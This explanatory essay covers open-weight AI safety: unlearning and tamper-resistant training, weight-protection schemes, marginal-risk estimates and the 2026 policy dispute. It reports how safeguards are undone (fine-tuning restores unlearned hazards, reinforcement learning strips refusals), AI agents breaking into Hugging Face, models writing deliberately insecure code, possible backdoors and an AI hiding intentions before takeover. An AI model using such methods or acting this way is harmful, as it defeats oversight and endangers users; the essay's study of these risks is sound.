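Developers who have already trained a model on unfiltered data can try to remove hazardous knowledge through unlearning. A well-known method, RMU, retrains the model so that hazardous text turns its internal activity into noise, while ordinary text affects it as before. The model then does little better than guessing on questions about the hazardous subject. RMU needs far less computing power than training a new model.

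*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) later showed that fine-tuning RMU models on ten examples unrelated to the hazard restored most of their hazardous ability. A model can't learn virology from ten unrelated examples, so the unlearning must have blocked access to the knowledge without erasing it.

Deeb and Roger (2024) reached the same conclusion with a different method in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* They applied unlearning to a set of facts, retrained the model on some of them, and then tested it on the others. The facts were independent, so knowing some did not help in guessing the rest. The model still recovered 88% of its original accuracy on the facts left out of the retraining.

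Tamper-resistant training aims to make a model's safeguards harder to remove by fine-tuning. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Tamirisa and colleagues repeatedly simulated an attacker fine-tuning a copy of the model, each time adjusting the original weights to make the same attack less effective. They reported that the safeguards withstood hundreds of steps of real fine-tuning.

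That kind of result depends heavily on which attacks the researchers try. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) re-examined published defences in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* and found that small changes to an attack, such as reordering its training examples, could defeat a defence that had appeared to hold. The developer has to choose a defence before release, after which an attacker can keep changing the settings until something works. The broader TamperBench tests also broke all five specially hardened Llama models they included.

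These results make filtering the better choice for a developer who can afford to train a new model. Unlearning may still be worth adding to a model whose only other protection is refusals, since it costs little and stops people who don't know how to retrain a model. But a developer who uses it should describe the model's dangerous abilities as hidden rather than removed, and test what happens when someone restores them.

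### Keeping the hazardous part separate

With filtering, a developer must either give everyone the same version of a model or pay for two training runs. Modular training is meant to produce both versions in one run by keeping hazardous abilities in a part of the model that the developer can remove. In July 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called research on modular training by his company and AE Studio a promising way to make open-weight models safer.

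A developer can make weights less dangerous to publish by reserving a small share of them for hazardous material before training starts. Training normally adjusts all of a model's weights a little for each document. With modular training, a document labelled hazardous changes only the reserved weights, and ordinary documents train the others to work without them. After training, the developer deletes the reserved weights and publishes the rest. It can keep the complete model on its own servers for customers it has vetted, such as vaccine researchers.

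Modular training may also tolerate labelling mistakes better than filtering does. When a filter misses a dangerous document, the whole model learns from it. In modular training, the weights reserved for that subject may absorb much of what the document teaches. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025), a study linked to Anthropic, tested this by removing biology knowledge from small models trained on Wikipedia. When some labels were wrong, its method kept more useful knowledge than filtering did for the same amount of removal. Restoring the biology knowledge took seven times as many fine-tuning steps as it did with RMU, an unlearning method.

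A sevenfold increase in a very small number may still leave it small, and small models trained on an encyclopedia are very different from a frontier system. Like filtering, removing part of a model is weaker protection when someone supplies the missing facts in the prompt. The complete model also becomes a more attractive target, because a thief who takes the reserved weights could put them back into every published copy.

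Amodei mentioned the research while explaining that Anthropic does not want a ban on open-weight models. He described the methods only as possibly promising, which is about as much as the evidence supports. He argued that testing before release should decide whether a particular open model is safe enough.

### Weights in protected form

Some schemes disguise a model's weights without changing its abilities. Their designers want to let people run the model on their own machines, without sending data to a host, while the developer keeps control of the original. Ideally, the disguise would also stop people from retraining the model for harmful purposes.

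Cryptographic methods can run a model without revealing its weights, with well-founded guarantees, but they are still orders of magnitude too slow for large models. *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) examines a faster scheme called TaylorMLP. It replaces the weights in certain layers with the coefficients of a Taylor series, a sum of simple terms that approximates a more complicated function.

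A single made-up unit is enough to show the idea. Suppose it calculates e^(wx) from an input x, and the secret weight w is 2. The developer keeps w private and publishes an approximation that works near x = 1:

e^(wx) ≈ 7.39 + 14.78(x − 1) + 14.78(x − 1)² + …

Users can calculate the unit's output from these numbers without knowing w, but inputs further from 1 require more terms and so take longer. TaylorMLP uses this extra work to make the published model up to eight times slower, so that large-scale abuse costs more and the developer can still sell a fast version.

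But in this example anyone can find the secret by dividing the second coefficient by the first, since 14.78 / 7.39 = 2. TaylorMLP works on whole layers and is much more complicated, but Yang and colleagues still recovered the original weights from its published numbers.

They also proposed definitions that would let designers prove a scheme secure before anyone relies on it. The most basic asks whether an attacker who sees only the published version can reconstruct weights W* close to the originals, W. A scheme passes if, for every attacker with realistic computing power, the chance of success is negligible:

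Pr[W* ≈ W] ≤ ε

Here ε is a tiny number the designer chooses. A stricter definition requires that nobody can get the model's answers with less computing than the scheme is meant to impose. A scheme that fails the basic test also fails this one, because someone who has recovered the weights can run them at full speed. TaylorMLP failed even the basic test, which Yang and colleagues consider too weak to guarantee security in practice.

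Even a scheme that passed would do little about the dangers that worry governments most. These schemes are designed to make the user's copy give the same answers as the original, including answers to questions about weapons. The user could also collect those answers and distil them into an ordinary model without the disguise or the delay. Protected release therefore suits a company that wants to defend its investment better than one that wants to keep a dangerous ability from spreading.

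### What defenders lose, and who sees the filter

Security teams need many of the same skills as attackers. They search their own software for flaws, and often write an exploit to show that a flaw is serious enough to fix first. Moonshot's test would count these skills as offensive. When Hugging Face investigated the break-in of July 2026, it turned to open-weight models because closed models' safeguards had blocked it. Open models with less knowledge of hacking would probably have helped it less.

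The Indian Express reports that Moonshot makes a similar argument for publishing weights, claiming that open models help more organisations inspect their own software, including older systems that get little attention. Removing security material from the model is hard to reconcile with this argument. The small size of the cut may be a compromise, but if it preserves most of the model's value to defenders, it does the same for criminals.

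The balance is better in biology, where far fewer people need the hazardous knowledge for their work. Some do, though, and the harmless documents that a crude filter removes are likely to come from neighbouring subjects such as vaccine research. A test on unrelated subjects would not detect that loss. Developers could measure it by asking specialists to use the filtered and unfiltered models for their ordinary work.

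Outsiders can judge a filter far better if its developer publishes its list of terms and its classifier, but publishing them also helps attackers. Poisoners can use them to get their text past the filter. Someone who wants to undo the filtering can run the filter on a public collection of web pages and retrain the model on the pages it rejects. If the filter wrongly rejects many harmless pages, the rejected pages would be less useful for retraining, though still a smaller and more relevant set than the open web.

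A developer can withhold its filter and still report how much text it removed, on which subjects, and what effect this had. Moonshot published scores with and without its filtering. Maier calls this rare and suggests asking other developers, open and closed, to do the same. An auditor with access to the filter and both versions of the model could confirm the comparison and measure how much retraining the filtered model needs to match the unfiltered model's scores.

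## Measuring the risk an open release adds

A developer can filter its training data, test the finished model and still not know whether to publish it. A score on a hacking test says something about what the model can do, but the harm from publishing it also depends on what attackers could do already. Researchers therefore try to estimate the added risk, often called marginal risk:

added risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

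Expected harm is the average harm across all possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is. For common crimes such as fraud or computer break-ins, it is roughly the number of attempts, times the share that succeed, times the damage per success.

People disagree most about what attackers would have without the release. They might have only a search engine, an older open-weight model, or a closed model that they can trick into helping. Each of these baselines gives a different estimate of the added risk.

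### An example with invented numbers

In an example with made-up numbers, 1,000 people a year attempt a certain kind of attack, and their chance of success depends on the best tool they can get.

| Best tool attackers can get | Success rate | Successful attacks a year |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine | 1% | 10 |
| Closed model whose safeguards hold | 1.5% | 15 |
| Last open-weight model | 4% | 40 |
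| New open-weight model | 5% | 50 |

The closed model helps attackers slightly more than the search engine does because it still assists with the harmless parts of the job. The new open model adds 40 attacks a year compared with the search engine, 35 compared with the closed model and 10 compared with the last open model. A critic and a supporter of the release could therefore quote different figures, both correct, by choosing different baselines.

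The relevant figure for a developer deciding today is 10. People already have copies of the last open model, so there will be 40 successful attacks a year even if the new one stays private. The number would also stay at 40 if the developer offered the new model only as a hosted service with good safeguards, because attackers would keep using the old model. The figure of 35 applies to a developer about to publish the first capable model, when attackers have no open alternative.

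The added risk would be smaller if attackers could jailbreak the hosted version of the new model. If they succeeded 4.8% of the time, keeping the weights private would prevent only two attacks a year. If a rival is going to publish an equally good model in six months, withholding this one prevents about five attacks in total. But if the new model is easier to use, another 200 people might try, which would bring the number of successful attacks to 60 and double the added risk to 20. Laboratory tests can estimate success rates, but they provide almost no information about how many people will try.

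### Ten harmless releases

Suppose ten developers publish one model each, and each model raises the success rate by one percentage point over the one before. The rate would rise from the search engine's 1% to 11%. A rule that allowed each release to add at most ten attacks a year would approve all ten models, and the yearly total would rise from 10 to 110.

The tenth developer could truthfully say that its model added little and that someone else would soon have published a similar one. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) think researchers should leave this argument out of their decisions and instead ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

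That is good advice for a government, or for a group of developers that can agree on a limit, because they could stop the whole series of releases. A single developer would find it harder to follow if its rivals will publish anyway, since it would lose users by holding back and prevent few attacks. But it can still track the total added risk by measuring its model against a fixed point in the past as well as against last month's release.

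### What the evidence showed in 2024

The term "marginal risk" became common in this debate in early 2024. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed assessing one kind of misuse at a time, in six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
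3. Describe the defences that exist without open models.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Judge how easily defenders could deal with the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

They checked seven earlier studies, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, against these steps and found six incomplete. Those six were not necessarily wrong, but on their own they could not show that open models had made society less safe.

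Kapoor and colleagues then worked through two cases themselves, with opposite results. In one, attackers use open models to find software flaws. They judged the added risk to be low because attackers had long had automated tools for this, defenders could use language models too, and there was no known evidence that criminals had succeeded in automating the search with open models.

The other case was fake sexual images of real people. Tools for making them already existed, and one Telegram bot had produced more than 100,000 such images of women. But users could fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person and then share it with people who had no technical skill. Many of these models ran on a laptop or even a phone, and they had already caused documented harm. Here the added risk was considerable and good defences were scarce, so a single judgement about all open models would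 have been wrong about one of the two cases.

Even a complete assessment of this kind is not enough to decide whether to release a model, because it leaves out the benefits and cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of yet.

The US government adopted the same idea that summer. President Biden had asked the Commerce Department for a report on open weights. The department's telecommunications agency, NTIA (2024), recommended watching for risks without restricting the weights of the systems then available. NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it was greater than the risk from similar closed models, greater than the risk from other technology such as search engines, and greater than the risk from weights already in circulation. In the invented example, the last condition brings the answer down to 10.

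NTIA added that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another one. It also noted that researchers mostly studied models that were already public, so the evidence that would justify restricting a model might arrive only after its release. Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) quotes the agency's admission that "quantifying the marginal risks and benefits is extremely difficult". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, observed that people facing this kind of uncertainty tend to fall back on the benefits or risks they already care about most.

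Governments have since begun to collect some of the missing evidence. According to NIST, the American testing institute CAISI examined Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from November 2025, and found it only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. By July 2026, CAISI and its British counterpart were able to publish results for Kimi K3 a few days before its weights were due. CTC Sentinel (2026) reports that an executive order of June 2, 2026 directed American agencies to set up a voluntary review of models before release and a classified process for measuring their hacking ability. These steps partly solve NTIA's timing problem, though developers can decline a voluntary review and the public may never see classified results.

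The low 2024 estimate of the risk from hacking was for models far weaker than the ones people can download now, so it is no longer a guide to the risk of a new release.

### OpenAI attacks its own model

OpenAI tried to measure the added risk before it published the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025. Its researchers retrained the larger version to be as dangerous as they could make it (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). They simulated an attacker who had skilled staff and more than a million dollars' worth of computing, and who could retrain such a model but not build one from scratch.

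They used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with dangerous requests, which brought refusals close to zero without reducing its general ability. For biology, they also trained it to search the web and to find mistakes that another model had inserted into laboratory procedures. For hacking, they trained it on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver must break into a system to find a hidden piece of text.

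The researchers compared the result with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, and with OpenAI's closed model o3. For the biology tests, they used a version of o3 without refusals to estimate the most an attacker could get from the closed model by jailbreaking it.

In biology, the retrained gpt-oss generally scored highest among the open models, though often by a small margin. On tests run with SecureBio, it scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's model with web access and about the same as o3. On OpenAI's own four biology tests, it beat o3 by one point on one and scored lower on the other three.

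The hacking results were weaker. The retrained model scored below o3 on every test and barely improved on the original gpt-oss. No model completed any of the simulated networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries at each professional-level challenge to solve 75% of them. An attacker could make that many tries on a private copy of some software, but on a live system the failed attempts would probably be noticed.

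OpenAI had already judged o3 below its "High" risk level in both subjects. It concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to what people could do in biology without significantly advancing the frontier, and this contributed to its decision to publish.

These comparisons can both overstate and understate the risk that gpt-oss adds. OpenAI did not retrain the other open models, which would probably have scored higher if it had, so gpt-oss's lead over them may be smaller than it looks. But the comparison with o3 uses a version without refusals, so it understates what gpt-oss adds for an attacker who cannot jailbreak o3.

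The researchers may also have underestimated the model's potential. They had little training data, with no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software, and they did not restore the biological text that OpenAI had filtered out. Most of the tests used harmless questions about difficult steps, and none measured whether the model would help a real person get further towards a weapon. Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of releases could lead to a high level of risk without any single release clearly increasing it, and they advised developers to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk.

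### Kimi K3 against which baseline?

The risk added by Kimi K3's release is more usefully measured by comparing it with GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at hacking, than with the leading American models. On ExploitBench, which tests writing exploits, K3 scored 32.2% and GLM-5.2 scored 24.4%. Most of the attention to the British and American tests of K3 went to how far it trailed the leading American models. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, presented the results as a challenge to Washington's anxiety about Chinese models.

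ExploitBench tests models on 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs the code in web pages. It gives partial credit on a scale that, according to TechInformed, ranges from reaching the vulnerable code to executing code of the attacker's choice. K3 never reached the end of the scale, while the leading American models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

K3's progress was clearer on the simulated company network, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and K3 reached step 17. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself once somebody had given it initial access.

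K3 was therefore well behind the closed models but still a real advance on the models anyone could already download. How much its release helped criminals depends on the closed models' safeguards. If those safeguards hold, the release gave criminals an ability they had lacked, but criminals who can get past them already had access to something better.

The institutes ran only some of their usual tests because of the way Moonshot hosted the model, and their estimate of its overall hacking ability comes from ExploitBench alone. They did not report retraining K3 to bring out its full ability, which OpenAI had done with gpt-oss, and the assessment did not cover biology. It also soon went out of date, because Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro about three months after K3's. The newer model's listed ExploitBench score is 74.7, close to the 76.2% that the leading American models averaged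 in July, though the conditions may have differed.

### Four to seven months

The gap can also be measured in time. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) matched the best open models with closed models that performed about as well and counted the months between their release dates. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten through most of 2025.

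The lower figure comes from 70 short hacking tasks, each attempted five times. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on them as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. The higher figure comes from the simulated company network, where GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of this kind. A model may also stall there because it fails to keep track of a long task, even if it has the hacking skill for the next step.

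AISI calls the lag a window for preparation. Defenders who can use the best closed models have those months to find and fix flaws before anyone can download a model of similar ability. The lag also suggests that, if it stays the same, a leading developer that keeps its weights private delays public access to similar hacking ability by about half a year.

The lag between open and closed models may change. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and the institute says it cannot predict from its results whether open models will repeat them. Even if the lag stays constant, the danger can grow, because four months of fast progress add more ability than four months of slow progress. AISI probably underestimates the open models slightly, since it made no special effort to get the most out of them, and its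 figures apply only to hacking.

The price of an attempt matters too. One full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the cost of one Opus run. Repeated attempts can partly make up for a lower success rate, as long as nobody notices the failures.

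### What defenders gain

None of these measurements subtracts the attacks that defenders prevent with the same models. In the invented example, if defenders used the new model to stop 10 of the 50 attacks, it would add no risk.

Hugging Face benefited from using open-weight models to investigate a break-in it suffered, as CBS News describes, but the benefit of a release to defenders should also be measured against what they could have done without it. The company might have managed with an older open model, or with a closed one if the developer had exempted its investigators from the safeguards that blocked them. The case is good evidence that defenders need some capable model that won't refuse their requests, but weaker evidence that they need the weights of each new model to be public.

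Shevlane and Dafoe describe when publishing knowledge helps defenders more than attackers. They wrote about AI research in general, nearly three years before ChatGPT, but their conditions apply to weights too. Attackers gain little if they could have found or obtained the knowledge anyway, or if they lack the skill to use it. Those who gain most are in what the paper calls a "Goldilocks zone", able to apply the knowledge but not to produce it. Publishing the weights brings in attackers who could never have afforded to train a model.

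Publication helps defenders when it gives them new information and brings more people to work on the problem. An effective solution must also exist and reach everyone who needs it at a reasonable cost. Ordinary software flaws often meet these conditions because programmers can usually write a fix within weeks and send it out over the internet.

Publishing a security flaw helps defenders less when the flaw is hard to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system in each building. Publishing nuclear research in the 1960s would have helped defenders even less, since knowing how to build a centrifuge for enriching uranium does not help anyone build a better bunker.

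Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would, on balance, harm security in a significant share of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They were thinking mainly of systems that imitate people. Criminals who fake a chief executive's voice on the phone, for example, exploit the habit of trusting a familiar voice, which nobody can patch the way they would patch a software flaw.

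This pessimistic conclusion applies less well to hacking. An open model that can find a flaw in a program can also help the program's maintainers find it, and they can fix the program even though nobody can withdraw the model. Defenders gain the advantage only if they look first and users install the fix. Kapoor and colleagues point out that defenders have to deal with every flaw, while an attacker needs only one that works.

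Attackers probably have an advantage over defenders in biology, because some viruses, such as HIV, are very hard to vaccinate against, and nobody can send out a vaccine like a software update. Kapoor and colleagues question how much open models add to the risk. They cite two studies from 2024 in which language models gave people no significant advantage over the internet in finding the information needed for a biological attack, and they note that information may not be the main obstacle. But those studies tested models much older than today's.

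Rare disasters are also harder to measure than common crimes. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a release raises the yearly chance of an attack that kills a million people from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. The release would add 100 expected deaths a year, but decades of records would probably contain no attack, with or without it. A developer can learn from experience whether its models have made hacking more common, but for biological weapons it has to rely on estimates, because proof would come only after an attack.

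### Stricter limits for open weights

In November 2026 Concordia AI and Z.AI published a procedure for open-weight developers that starts from similar considerations. Tse and colleagues ask a developer to judge four things together:

- deployment environment, meaning where people will use the model and what controls apply there
- threat source, meaning who or what could cause harm, from ordinary users with a jailbreak they found online to groups with resources like the developer's own
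- enabling capability, meaning what the model can do that makes a particular harm possible
- societal resilience, meaning how well society can withstand the harm and recover, for example because suppliers of synthetic DNA check what their customers order

A model crosses the threshold when its environment, threats and capability together outpace what society can absorb.

The same model can cross this threshold as a download but stay below it as a hosted service, because a host's controls remove some of the danger, while a download reaches every kind of attacker at once. The developer of a hosted model can also test it with its safeguards on, whereas an open-weight developer has to test the most dangerous version that a well-funded group could make from the weights. Tse and colleagues therefore want extra tests or restrictions to start at a lower level of measured ability when a developer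 plans to publish the weights.

They sort the outcomes into three zones. The developer publishes the weights in the green zone, restricts access or releases the model in stages in the yellow zone, and suspends the release in the red zone. Their example of a staged release is Z.AI's own GLM-5.3. The company cited the model's potential for misuse and let vetted security partners test it first, then opened access more widely, and published the weights last.

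The procedure gives no formula for combining the four judgements, so two careful developers could reach opposite decisions about the same model. It also leaves out the danger of a model escaping human control, because Tse and colleagues found no substantial evidence that open release makes this worse.

Its use of baselines is more questionable. Tse and colleagues recommend the most intensive testing for open models that exceed the best closed ones, and lighter measures for those well below. By that standard, an open model could need less scrutiny because closed models had improved, even though attackers cannot download those. Kimi K3 scored less than half the American average on ExploitBench and still completed a network attack. The procedure has two protections against this mistake: fixed red lines for unacceptable dangers, and regular reviews by developers of whether small increases have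 added up. A developer that takes those seriously would base the amount of testing mainly on what the model can do and what it adds to existing open models.

If the assessment includes resilience, whether a release is acceptable can change over time. A model that is too dangerous to publish in July might be acceptable in December if defenders have fixed the flaws it can find by then. But it would still be as dangerous in countries where nobody has fixed them.

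## How developers and governments argue over open weights

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. Within a day it overtook Anthropic's Fable 5 on a widely watched leaderboard for coding web pages, which The Wire China calls a first for a Chinese model. The next day China's president, Xi Jinping, told a conference in Shanghai to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source".

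The Trump administration considered sanctions on Chinese developers that it accused of distilling American models. Soon after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, alarmed lawmakers proposed a compulsory "kill switch" for AI models, according to CNA's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models*. Developers cannot add such a switch to copies that others have already downloaded.

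Companies that used Chinese models feared a ban. On July 22, a group of more than 200 startups wrote to two senior officials to oppose one, arguing that it would weaken American startups and create a monopoly for the AI giants, according to The Indian Express' *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI*. Much larger companies joined the argument two days later.

### The letter of July 24

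Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, posted an open letter from 25 companies. Microsoft hosts the letter under the title *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). More than 270 organisations had signed it by August 3, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026).

Most of the letter is about access, competition and control. A company that adapts an open-weight model can keep its data to itself and avoid depending on a single supplier. It can also use a cheap specialised model for routine work and pay for the most powerful models only when a task needs them.

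The signatories write that openness "may be one of the most important paths to AI safety and security". They argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need similarly capable models to detect and simulate attacks. When a model is open, many teams can examine it, find weaknesses and develop safeguards. Closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and if a society relies on only a few of them, each is a single point of failure.

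The signatories ask the government to give startups and researchers more computing power, pay for shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions". They also want the law to treat distillation as a normal technique and target only unlawful copying.

Many of the signatories would profit from this. Nvidia sells chips to companies that run models and publishes its own models. Amazon and Microsoft rent out computers that customers use to run open-weight models. The chief executives of Microsoft and Palantir had already argued publicly that such models would help control the cost of AI. DoorDash, a food delivery company that uses several families of Chinese models, also signed.

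OpenAI and Google mainly sell closed models. They did not sign the letter at first but did so over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Signing required little of them, because the letter does not commit anyone to publish a model.

### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic was the most prominent company that did not sign. Critics, including White House adviser David Sacks, accused it of using safety concerns to protect its business. On July 27 Dario Amodei replied that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models".

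Amodei mainly fears that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States has and use them for military superiority or for repression at home. This danger does not depend on whether anyone publishes the weights, since the most dangerous model might be one that a developer trains in secret and gives only to an army.

His second fear is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. He thinks open-weight models may carry a higher risk because their developers cannot monitor or withdraw them. But he argues that stopping American companies from using them would not help, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

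Amodei wants the government to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China and to act against large-scale distillation. He also wants mandatory tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release. The tests would cover hacking, biology and alignment (whether a model behaves as its developer intends). Weaker models built by startups and universities would be exempt. The tests would need to apply worldwide, and Amodei thinks China might agree at least on biological weapons, which threaten it too.

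These proposals would also benefit Anthropic. The measures on chips and distillation would slow its Chinese competitors. Tests would cost Anthropic money too, but its hosted models could pass them using filters, which open-weight developers cannot rely on. Amodei acknowledges that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition but says this was never his aim.

The letter and the reply both oppose a ban, accept that open weights help competition and customers, and want narrow measures against unlawful distillation. They disagree about whether openness makes models safer, and the letter's signatories do not ask for compulsory tests before release.

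Amodei does not say what should happen to an open-weight model that does badly in the tests. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, points out that Anthropic supports only open-weight models without dangerous capabilities, while the industry expects open-weight models to have dangerous hacking ability within a year. If governments only passed models without dangerous capabilities, mandatory testing would in effect ban the release of the best open-weight models.

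### Who gains from scrutiny

Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* lists several serious faults that outsiders have found in Chinese open-weight models. In 2025 the security company CrowdStrike, which later signed the July letter, tested DeepSeek's R1 with prompts that mentioned subjects such as Tibet. R1 became up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws, even when the subject had nothing to do with the task. In June 2026 the consulting firm Booz Allen found that three quarters of the Chinese coding models it tested wrote less secure code when the prompt mentioned that the user worked for the American government.

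These findings show the value of outside testing, but they are weaker evidence that testers need the weights. Testers can also change a prompt and examine the resulting code on a closed model. Having the weights still helps, because the developer cannot block the testers or change the model partway through. The American testing institute CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as American models did. It got this result with downloaded weights, so a filter on DeepSeek's website could not have been the only cause.

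American officials also worry that a Chinese developer might train hidden behaviour into a model, and publishing the weights does little to show whether it has. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, knows of no public evidence of a backdoor planted by the Chinese state, but argues that users should not have to prove there is none. To rule out a backdoor, users would need at least the training data and proof that the developer trained the model on it, and DeepSeek and Alibaba publish neither.

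Scrutiny also seems to matter little to the companies that use these models. From April to November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party investigated three of them: Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Uren (2026) reports in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* that all three said they chose models for performance, cost, speed and flexibility. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token through an online interface. In August, open-weight models, most of them Chinese, received 60% of the tokens that American customers sent through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models.

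Flexibility depends on having the weights. Anysphere built its own coding model by training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 further, which it could not have done with a model it could only query. But a company can retrain a model without knowing how it works or whether it is safe. Companies, then, choose open weights mainly for price and flexibility, although researchers use the same downloads to look for faults.

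The claim about defenders does not depend on transparency either. Hugging Face used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 during the July break-in because it needed a model that would not refuse to help, and that did not require anyone to inspect the weights.

Amodei disputes that wide access generally favours defenders and thinks the opposite is "at least as likely". His example is a model that could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, when defending against the virus would take years even in the best case. His example is about biology and the signatories' is about hacking, so both sides could be right about their own example and wrong to generalise from it.

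### What nobody can take back

The signatories of the July letter accept that weights, once released, are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace, but they do not think this justifies a prohibition. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) consider these problems much more serious in *Beyond the Binary*, a report from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels. They argue that the lack of catastrophic misuse so far does not show that open-weight models are safe. If society waits for clear harm, it may discover that a model has crossed a dangerous threshold only after people everywhere have copies.

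Alexander also expects open release to become untenable, but he opposes fighting for a ban now. He thinks voters and politicians resist even the smallest sacrifice to prepare for a disaster, then react strongly, perhaps too strongly, once one has begun. He therefore argues that campaigners should demand action in advance only where waiting for the first disaster would be too late. He counts a takeover by a superintelligent AI as such a case, because the AI would hide its intentions until it was sure of winning.

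He does not put hacking there. Criminals with open-weight models might do billions of dollars of damage, but governments would then step in, long before the internet collapsed. He reasons similarly about biological attacks. Most people who attempt them are incompetent, and the median number of deaths in Wikipedia's list of attacks by non-state groups is zero. AI will make attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so an early attack with few victims would probably lead governments to ban open weights in time.

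The best counterargument, which Alexander raises himself, is that biological attacks are so rare, and AI improves so fast, that nobody may attempt one while models are still only slightly helpful. He thinks it more likely that AI would make attacks both more frequent and deadlier, and that hacking alone would get people's attention.

Another weakness in his argument, which he doesn't discuss, is that a ban after the first disaster would stop new releases but leave every earlier model in circulation. Waiting is safe only if the models already downloaded by then are not much more dangerous than the one that caused the disaster. Attackers may also find ways to make an old model more capable, for example by retraining it or connecting it to better tools.

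Alexander's prediction of panic may have had an early test in South Korea, where attackers breached several of the largest banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October 2026. The House committees, citing public reports, say that the attackers used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The committees called this an early warning, but their November recommendations did not include a general ban on open weights. That is slight evidence against his prediction, although American politicians might react differently to an attack at home. The breach is also a poor example of harm from published weights unless the attackers ran their own copy of the model. DeepSeek sells online access to its models, which the attackers could have used even if the company had never published any weights.

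Developers can show auditors a model's weights without releasing them to everyone, so the need for transparency is not enough to decide how much it should matter that a public release is irreversible. Customers who want to own their copy have a stronger reason to accept permanent release, because they benefit if the developer can never take the model back.

### When a supplier can cut off access

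American customers can lose access to a closed model quickly, as they did in June 2026. On June 12 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The restriction was temporary, and Hugging Face was able to try Fable during the July attack.

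A company running an open-weight model on its own machines would have lost nothing, and neither the US government nor the developer could have stopped it from using the model. The episode is good evidence for the signatories' warning about single points of failure. Alexander, who is neutral on open weights overall, thinks this independence is their main attraction. He writes that if people come to depend on AI for everything, open weights could be "the difference between being free yeomen vs. corporate serfs" (yeomen were farmers who owned the land they worked).

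A customer worried about losing access to a closed model could keep an older open-weight model in reserve. A hospital or a bank could use it to run its most important services until the main supplier returned. A contract with a second closed supplier would also help, unless the same government could cut off both. The risk of losing access is therefore a stronger reason to have some good open-weight models than to publish the weights of each new frontier model.

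Concentration can also be a security risk because one successful attack affects everybody. Open weights reduce this risk only if customers spread across many models instead of building on the same two or three.

The House committees point to dependence on China. They compare open-weight models to the cheap network equipment that American telephone companies bought from Huawei and ZTE. Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove that equipment. The committees argue that models are harder to trace than the equipment, because people can rename them and build them into other products. New Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

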